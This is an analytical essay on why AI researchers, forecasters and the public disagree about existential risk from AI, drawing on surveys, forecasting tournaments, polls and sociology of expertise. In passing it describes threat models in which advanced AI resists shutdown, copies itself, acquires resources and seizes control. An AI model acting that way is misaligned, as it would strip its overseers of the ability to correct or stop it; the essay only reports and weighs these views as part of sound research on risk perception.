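A test can show that a machine solves problems that people thought only a mind could solve, but not whether it understands them in the human sense. That dispute may never be settled, but the danger is the same either way, because a system that could break into a bank would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing about money.

Tests are also poor evidence of what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking control. A system that behaves well in an artificial situation may have good values, but it may also be too weak to take control, or may have recognised the test. Mitchell's doubts about whether intelligence can exist without emotions and common sense are relevant to which goals a machine would have, and researchers can't infer those goals from its score on a puzzle.

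The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe depend on people rather than machines. Nobody can tell from an ARC-AGI-3 score whether a government would close a profitable robot factory, or whether a hospital would keep a doctor in charge after the software had been right a thousand times in a row.

People can only set problems whose answers they can check. Once a machine gets everything right, its score can't show whether it is slightly better than the best human experts or as far beyond them as they are beyond a child. Soares fears the second kind of machine, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea of such a machine makes sense.

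## Whether knowing the arguments explains the gap

Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor have read the case for existential risk from AI and rejected it. Most AI researchers have never published anything on the subject, and David Krueger got the impression in Montreal that most of the people around him had never thought about it. If such researchers are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments, they should worry more once they do.

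### What 111 researchers had heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether researchers' knowledge of AI safety is linked to how worried they are. (P(doom) is an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

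Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

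Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because people could cause a catastrophe by misusing a less capable system. The 78% is therefore not the share of researchers who fear AGI.

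Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's summary gives this as the share who had "heard of" the idea, but the true share was higher because others had heard the name or knew a little about it. Even so, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

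The link between familiarity and concern is fairly weak, though Field calls it strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Even if unfamiliarity caused all of that 5%, most of the disagreement would have other causes.

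### Does knowledge cause the worry?

The correlation can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The mix of jobs in the sample could also produce the link. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, ten are safety researchers who all know the term "instrumental convergence" and are all worried. Ten of the other 90 also know the term, and worry is equally common among those who know it and those who don't, at 50%. Across the whole sample, 15 of the 20 people who know the term are worried (75%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). Knowing the term would seem to make people worry, even though outside the safety group those who know it are no more likely to be worried than those who don't.

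Field's argument would be just as weak in reverse. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could suggest that they worry because they don't understand the technology.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. That is more than twice the share who knew the term well or fairly well, so asking researchers whether they know the term probably exaggerates how many are unfamiliar with the argument.

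Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of whether arguments change minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per text, and each text took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect.

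### What researchers said when they heard the case

Field took the nine statements from interviews that Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held with AI researchers in February and March 2022. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) describes 86 video interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences, most of them senior graduate students. The invitation did not mention the risks of advanced AI, so it should not have attracted people who were already worried. About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

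Gates asked the researchers when AGI would arrive and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they had seen the same problem in existing systems. Others expected developers to test systems before using them, or thought ordinary progress would solve the problem.

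Researchers were much more resistant to Gates's other argument, that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Some said that developers would not design systems that way, or that people could physically stop the machine. Others suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates replied that a machine able to operate in the real world would probably work this out for itself. The suggestion to keep this from the AI sounds like a first reaction to the problem, and a few minutes' discussion could reasonably change it.

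Other objections would be harder to remove with information. Some researchers thought AGI would never exist, or that nobody could build it before fully understanding the brain. Some were more afraid of people misusing AI. The war in Ukraine began during the interviews and led some to mention nuclear weapons as a greater danger. Others said nobody could design safety measures without knowing what kind of AGI to expect. Gates had some sympathy with this last objection if AGI was centuries away, but thought it might arrive within 10 to 40 years.

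Gates reported only interim findings and didn't count how many researchers changed their minds. A count would have been hard to interpret, because Gates was arguing for one side and some people agree with an interviewer out of politeness. The interviews show that many researchers had not heard the arguments before, and that researchers often responded with an objection rather than agreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

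The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. Hadshar describes a tournament it held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The median expert in AI put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that discussing them for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions was not enough.

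In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a second attempt that addressed this complaint. In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped choose the concerned group. The sceptics read essays on the danger and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. The two groups argued online and in one-to-one calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

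They gave these probabilities that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Almost all of the change came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

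The sceptics' arguments probably explain only part of even that small change. Three of the six cited the more serious response to AI from governments and the public since the release of GPT-4, which they might have reacted to without joining the study. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another gave no reason.

The sixth had come to think that AI was more likely to take over without causing an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or an extreme collapse, such as a population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive under its rule would not count. This forecaster could therefore give a lower estimate while being just as worried that people would permanently lose control.

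In a survey at the end of the collaboration, each group gave a good account of the other's main arguments. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics did not mention the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made this argument, so the sceptics may not have heard it often.

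That argument mirrors the sceptics' own point that many things must go wrong before everyone dies. If extinction requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is about 3%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. Both calculations are correct, but forecasters who know both can still disagree about which one describes the future.

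Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

### What would change their minds

Participants and staff in the 2023 study proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would change people's forecasts for 2100. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and studied four in more detail.

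The question that would most narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5. They estimated that any single near-term question could explain roughly 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

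Arithmetic limits how large these effects can be. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher. If she did, her estimate should already be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The small effects therefore show only that the sceptics did not expect to see striking evidence, not that they would ignore it.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about progress in alignment, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer than any theoretical argument to the evidence the sceptics wanted, but it was not a clear case of an AI copying itself to survive or trying to keep power.

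Both groups also considered changes of mind among people like themselves highly informative. That can be sensible, because a trusted colleague may have noticed something important. But each group could also keep its view partly because its members are waiting for one another to change their minds.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Most of the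 sceptics evidently accepted that AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, but expected this to happen centuries later than the concerned group did.

Another reader of the Institute's summary argued that if a long argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This is a fair point, especially since people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have more reason than superforecasters to want the danger to be real. But superforecasters earned their records mainly on questions that were settled within two years, which is weak evidence that they can judge the rest of the century. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier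 than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers to the arguments are easier to persuade, at least in the short term. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares of MIRI explain why he thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent most of an hour answering counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote together, compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

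The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That looks like a jump from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
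| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what one would expect if information matters most to people who have little of it. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so we can conclude very little from that group. Before the talk, people who knew more did not give noticeably higher estimates than people who knew less, which counts against a simple link between knowledge and worry. But the respondents had all chosen to attend the talk, so their answers don't show what would happen in a typical machine learning department.

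The study probably exaggerates the lasting effect. People answered immediately after listening to a persuasive speaker, and some may have felt they ought to agree with him. The study had no comparison group and no later survey. Kestin and Soares also asked about earlier exposure only after the event. People surprised by the talk might then have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

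### Where the forecasters stand in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. In the first surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

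The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. So superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in 2023, now think serious harm from AI is slightly more likely than experts do. They may still doubt that AI will cause extinction, since someone can easily expect a fatal software error without expecting the end of humanity. The public's lower estimate also counts against the claim that the public is more worried than the experts.

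The Institute also asked about far greater disasters, in which AI helps to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the median expert at 12%. The panels were different, but the speed of progress seems to change a typical expert's forecast by 8 points, almost as much as the gap of about 10 points between the two groups in 2022.

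This need not conflict with the 2023 finding that progress in many AI abilities was a poor crux, because the same news can make everyone more worried without bringing them closer together. If a sceptic doubles her estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% and a concerned forecaster doubles his from 20% to 40%, the gap between them doubles. Panel members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time, much as LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether people will learn from failures.

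### How much disagreement is left

Not knowing the arguments explains some of researchers' calm about AI risk. Many had not heard of alignment when Gates called them, and some of their replies were easy to answer. But AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought very little about the subject gave a median risk of 5%, the same as researchers overall. Little evidence suggests that the typical researcher would put the risk much higher after an hour considering the arguments, and Field's readings produced no clear change.

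Further discussion removes very little of the disagreement among people who already know the arguments well. Eight weeks of discussion closed at most a fifth of the gap between the medians in the Institute's study, and less if we leave out the forecasters who were reacting to the news. The rest of the gap remained even though participants could explain each other's views. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't give a precise figure for the whole field. But its results make it very hard to believe that sceptics would share Hinton's fears if someone explained them properly.

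## What the public fears and how firmly

Many people tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity, but most have only a few seconds to answer, whereas the forecasters in the 2023 study had weeks to examine the arguments about existential risk. The claimed pattern holds only if the public also fears roughly what Hinton and Bengio fear.

How many Americans appear worried about AI depends heavily on the question asked. The lowest recent figure is in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the highest is from the Quinnipiac University Poll. The figures fall between these in a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH. YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, as did Yahoo/YouGov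 (2025).

| Poll | Sample | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
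| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

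Public First's 63% includes 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Politico reported that 63% said AI "could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) made a stronger claim, but only 37% chose an answer stronger than "moderate". Those who chose "moderate" may not be terrified, but they aren't sceptics either, since a "moderate" risk of extinction could easily mean something like Hinton's 10%. Only 22% told Public First that the risk was very small or zero.

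The share of people giving the strongest answers varies much less from poll to poll. In September and October 2026, 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain, 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 33% chose "high risk" in the ABC poll. So a third of American adults or slightly more express a strong fear of extinction when a pollster raises it.

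Questions about concern probably produce higher figures because people can answer them according to how bad something would be or how likely it is. A mother who thinks her child is unlikely to catch meningitis may still say she is very concerned about it, because it would be terrible. Another may say she isn't concerned, because her child is unlikely to catch it. A pollster can't tell from either answer how likely the mother thinks the disease is.

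### People who agree with every prediction

Yahoo/YouGov asked how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. A majority called each of them likely:

- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (61%).
- It will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can (64%).
- It will become so advanced that it helps to solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%).
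- It will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it (63%).
- It will destroy humanity (53%).

The first and fourth predictions are hard to reconcile. Because 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Some may have had a consistent view, for example that millions of mediocre machines could be as hard to control as one brilliant one. Others may have used "somewhat likely" for anything that could well happen. But many had probably never compared the predictions and found each one plausible as they read it.

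Even AI researchers answer surveys inconsistently. In each round of AI Impacts' survey, they gave dates more than 50 years apart for what should have been nearly the same event. The public's answers are at least as unsettled, so a single poll result is weak evidence of a firm belief.

### Pausing, slowing and stopping

In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits, and 22% did not know, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

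When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many who chose a pause in the Public First poll would probably have accepted slower progress if that had been an option.

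Support looks greater still when the question makes caution sound like common sense. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters told Fox News they favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who is happy with the present pace could easily consider it careful and choose the first answer.

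An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 asked about speed more neutrally, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is good evidence that most Americans would accept slower progress, though Quinnipiac did not mention any sacrifice by the respondents themselves.

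### How many put AI among their top issues

It takes little commitment to agree with a fear that a pollster describes. Jain's survey also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not include AI among their two issues.

That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two issues. They make up about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely, barely more than the 6% of all voters who put AI in their top two. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be a few points higher or lower than 7%. But people who said AI would probably end the human race were apparently little more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading political issue.

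According to the title of Jain's article, these voters "don't care". Some of them may care but think that no politician can do anything about it, or that the danger is far off and they have more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. The survey also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If the comparison is right, a weakly held fear could quickly become important after a disaster.

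A better test of what people worry about would be to let them answer in their own words, as O'Donovan and colleagues did with researchers. The Associated Press interviewed one of its respondents, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, who said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots "killed everybody", but said he didn't know where AI would end up.

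His is only one opinion, but the ABC poll ranked the risks in a similar order. 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction came last among the risks listed in the report on the poll. In YouGov's 2023 survey, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

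### What the fear rests on

Fear for jobs is widespread and growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in March 2026, up from 56% in April 2025. CBS News found in September that people who feared for jobs tended to be more pessimistic about AI generally. This doesn't show that either attitude causes the other, since people who are pessimistic by temperament may expect both unemployment and extinction.

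Distrust of AI companies is just as common. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought the companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers.

But distrust does not explain well why some people have become more afraid. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Distrust could also make people dismiss the companies' warnings. In the Public First poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were trying to market their products, but about half thought they were sincere. If Quinnipiac's respondents felt the same way, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders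 but think their warnings about extinction are sincere. It is reasonable to hold both views, because someone can think a manufacturer is greedy and still believe its warning that its product is dangerous.

Political loyalty seems to influence these fears more than it used to. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same AI progress, so the technology alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", which may have made his opponents more willing to believe them. But equal shares of Trump and Harris voters (17%) told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

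Films probably help people picture the danger, as *The Terminator* did for Theusch. But the film came out in 1984, so it can't easily explain changes since 2023, and none of these polls measured its influence.

The Public First interviews began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and one day after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Public First has no earlier answers to the same question, so it is unclear whether this news affected the results. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, despite the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since someone may find a chatbot useful at work and worry about what its successors will do.

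Polls give little support to the idea, which some academics suspect is true, that people fear AI because they don't understand it. When YouGov repeated its 2023 question to 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. In another survey, YouGov asked whether "a technology", rather than AI in particular, would end the human race, and 41% of all adults were concerned, compared with 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, and working in technology doesn't make anyone an expert on AI. Even so, if ignorance were the main cause of the fear, these groups should have been less concerned than everyone else.

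### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Experiments can show more directly whether warnings affect people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various dangers.

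The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, which is stronger evidence than the polls provide that warnings can cause some of the fear. The headlines did not make participants less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants were much more concerned about those harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

This result is evidence against the claim that talk of superintelligence makes the public forget the people AI is already hurting, which is one version of the complaint that divided AI safety from AI ethics. Another version is that such talk takes up newspaper space and governments' time. The experiments did not test this, because they did not measure what editors or politicians do. They also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage may have a different effect.

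### How the public compares with researchers

The public is much gloomier about AI in general than researchers are. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 47% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity and 10% a mostly positive one. Of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The questions differed, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

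Pew Research Center (2025) made a closer comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 it asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American experts found through AI conferences. Similar shares of the public (66%) and the experts (70%) were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information, but 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with only 25% of the experts. The difference over jobs could reflect what the experts know, or how good AI has been for their own careers.

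Many of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey who were optimistic about AI also saw large risks. Many Americans are ambivalent too. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

Americans are also more worried about AI than most other publics. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. The question was about AI in general rather than extinction, but the differences between countries are a good reason not to treat American polls as the opinion of the public everywhere.

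### Whether the public fears what Hinton fears

The public agrees with some prominent figures in AI on several points. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, which is central to Hinton's argument. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also want slower progress, and in September 2026 Amodei and Altman said they did too. Ordinary researchers are more divided. About as many respondents to AI Impacts' survey preferred a faster pace as a slower one.

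But much of the public's fear is about harm to workers and misuse of AI. People who told AP-NORC they wanted human control were about equally keen on protecting workers. CBS News and Quinnipiac both found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. This is closer to what Bengio said in May 2023, when he worried mainly about misuse, than to what he and Hinton say now.

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity, so at least 14% must have thought both. That is more than a quarter of those who expected destruction. They may have had weapons or hackers in mind, or nothing in particular, but they can't have been relying on Hinton's argument, which is about machines becoming more intelligent than people.

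The public sometimes rates the risks of AI lower than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the typical member of the public thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 was much less likely than the typical expert did. Many people will say they fear the end of humanity, yet give lower odds than experts do to a much smaller disaster.

The public and the most worried leading researchers agree fairly well on what governments should do, but only some of the public seem to share the researchers' reasons. Politicians have good reason to take the polls seriously, because people are entitled to want a technology controlled whether they fear superintelligence or unemployment. The polls give much less reason to think Hinton is right, because few of the people who give the same answer are likely to have checked his argument.

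## Four explanations tested against the cases

Many Americans share Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI but not his reasons for it, so a single cause is unlikely to explain who fears AI and who doesn't. Four causes might each explain part of the difference: how close people are to the work, what they stand to gain, how they came to be in the group being compared, and how much evidence they want before they act.

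### Distance from the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that people who rely on a technology without producing the technical knowledge behind it have the fewest doubts about it. Those who produce the knowledge have more doubts because they know its weaknesses, and people who are alienated from the technology have the most. He called it an oversimplification to expect, as most people would, that those closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it are afraid. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident users form a dip in the middle, the certainty trough.

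The idea draws on his study of American nuclear missiles, which won a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science, according to *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019). The accuracy of these missiles was hard to establish. If ten missiles land within a hundred metres of each other but half a kilometre from the target, their guidance is consistent but inaccurate. The New York Review of Books called the distance between the centre of such a group and the target "bias", and reported that it made the predicted accuracy impossible to achieve with any certainty.

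According to a blog post on the study, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), people who produced the missile accuracy figures were often less sure of them than people who relied on them. Supporters of bomber aircraft had the most doubts. One was Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' accuracy an issue when he ran for president in 1964. The post objects that Goldwater had a political reason to doubt the missiles, besides being further from the engineering. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used the same doubts to argue for bombers, for larger warheads and for a more dovish defence policy. Doubt at the far end of the curve therefore reflects politics as well as distance from the engineering.

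The trough would fit the popular pattern if leading researchers were the doubtful makers, sceptical academics the confident users and the public the doubtful outsiders. But sceptical academics such as Melanie Mitchell think AI works less well than its makers claim, which puts them closer to Goldwater than to a committed user. The committed users are more likely to be people who have staked a product or a budget on AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found some sign of this, since researchers in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to be worried about hype (7%, against 4%), and committed users should have the fewest doubts if the trough applies.

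Uncertainty also affects fear differently depending on what people doubt. A commander who doubts that an enemy missile can hit his base has less reason to be afraid of it. Likewise, someone who doubts that AI will become powerful will be calmer, while someone who doubts that people can control it will be more frightened. LeCun doubts that language models will ever be that capable, and Hinton doubts that people will control their successors, though both are as close to the technology as anyone. The people building deep learning in Montreal had doubts, as MacKenzie would predict, but their doubts were about how far it could go, which made David Krueger's warning sound sillier.

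The expectation that MacKenzie rejected fits people's overall judgements of AI's risks and benefits fairly well. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes earlier research in which the public tended to see more risk than experts did. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same for AI. Among the British public, 28% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

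Harry Collins, another sociologist, sums up a related idea as "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explained that the further people are from scientific work, the more "decisively perfect" or wrong it looks. Specialists keep hearing each other's objections, while everyone else gets a shortened account from colleagues or the news. People who must decide whether to fund or ban something also have little use for small uncertainties.

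O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports Collins because there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. But they don't report how sure people at different distances from AI were of their views. They found a wide range of worries, and a group can have a wide range of opinions without anyone in it being uncertain. If 50 researchers are sure that AI will destroy humanity and 50 are sure that it won't, the group is divided but nobody in it is uncertain.

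They also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues that comes closer to a test. About 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This fits Collins's view, since people who know a subject well often have mixed feelings about it. But 46% of the public were classed as "ambiguous", compared with 29% of the scientists, and Collins would expect outsiders to be more decisive.

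Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, analysed surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI were more likely to support self-driving vehicles, automated surgery and automated cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. This resembles MacKenzie's pattern, in which users have less doubt than outsiders. But in YouGov's late-2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than adults in general.

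It is also hard to say who is closest to AI. Lahsen found that the makers and users of climate models were hard to tell apart, and that the makers were sometimes worse than the users at spotting a model's faults. An engineer who trains a language model may similarly know less about its weaknesses than an outsider who spends all day trying to break it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which strongly criticises people who ignore the danger, argues that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. If so, safety researchers are the insiders. Field did find that researchers who knew less about safety tended to worry less, though only slightly. But MacKenzie and Collins would both expect insiders to have doubts, whereas Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety organisation, is surer of disaster than almost anyone.

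### Money, careers and pride

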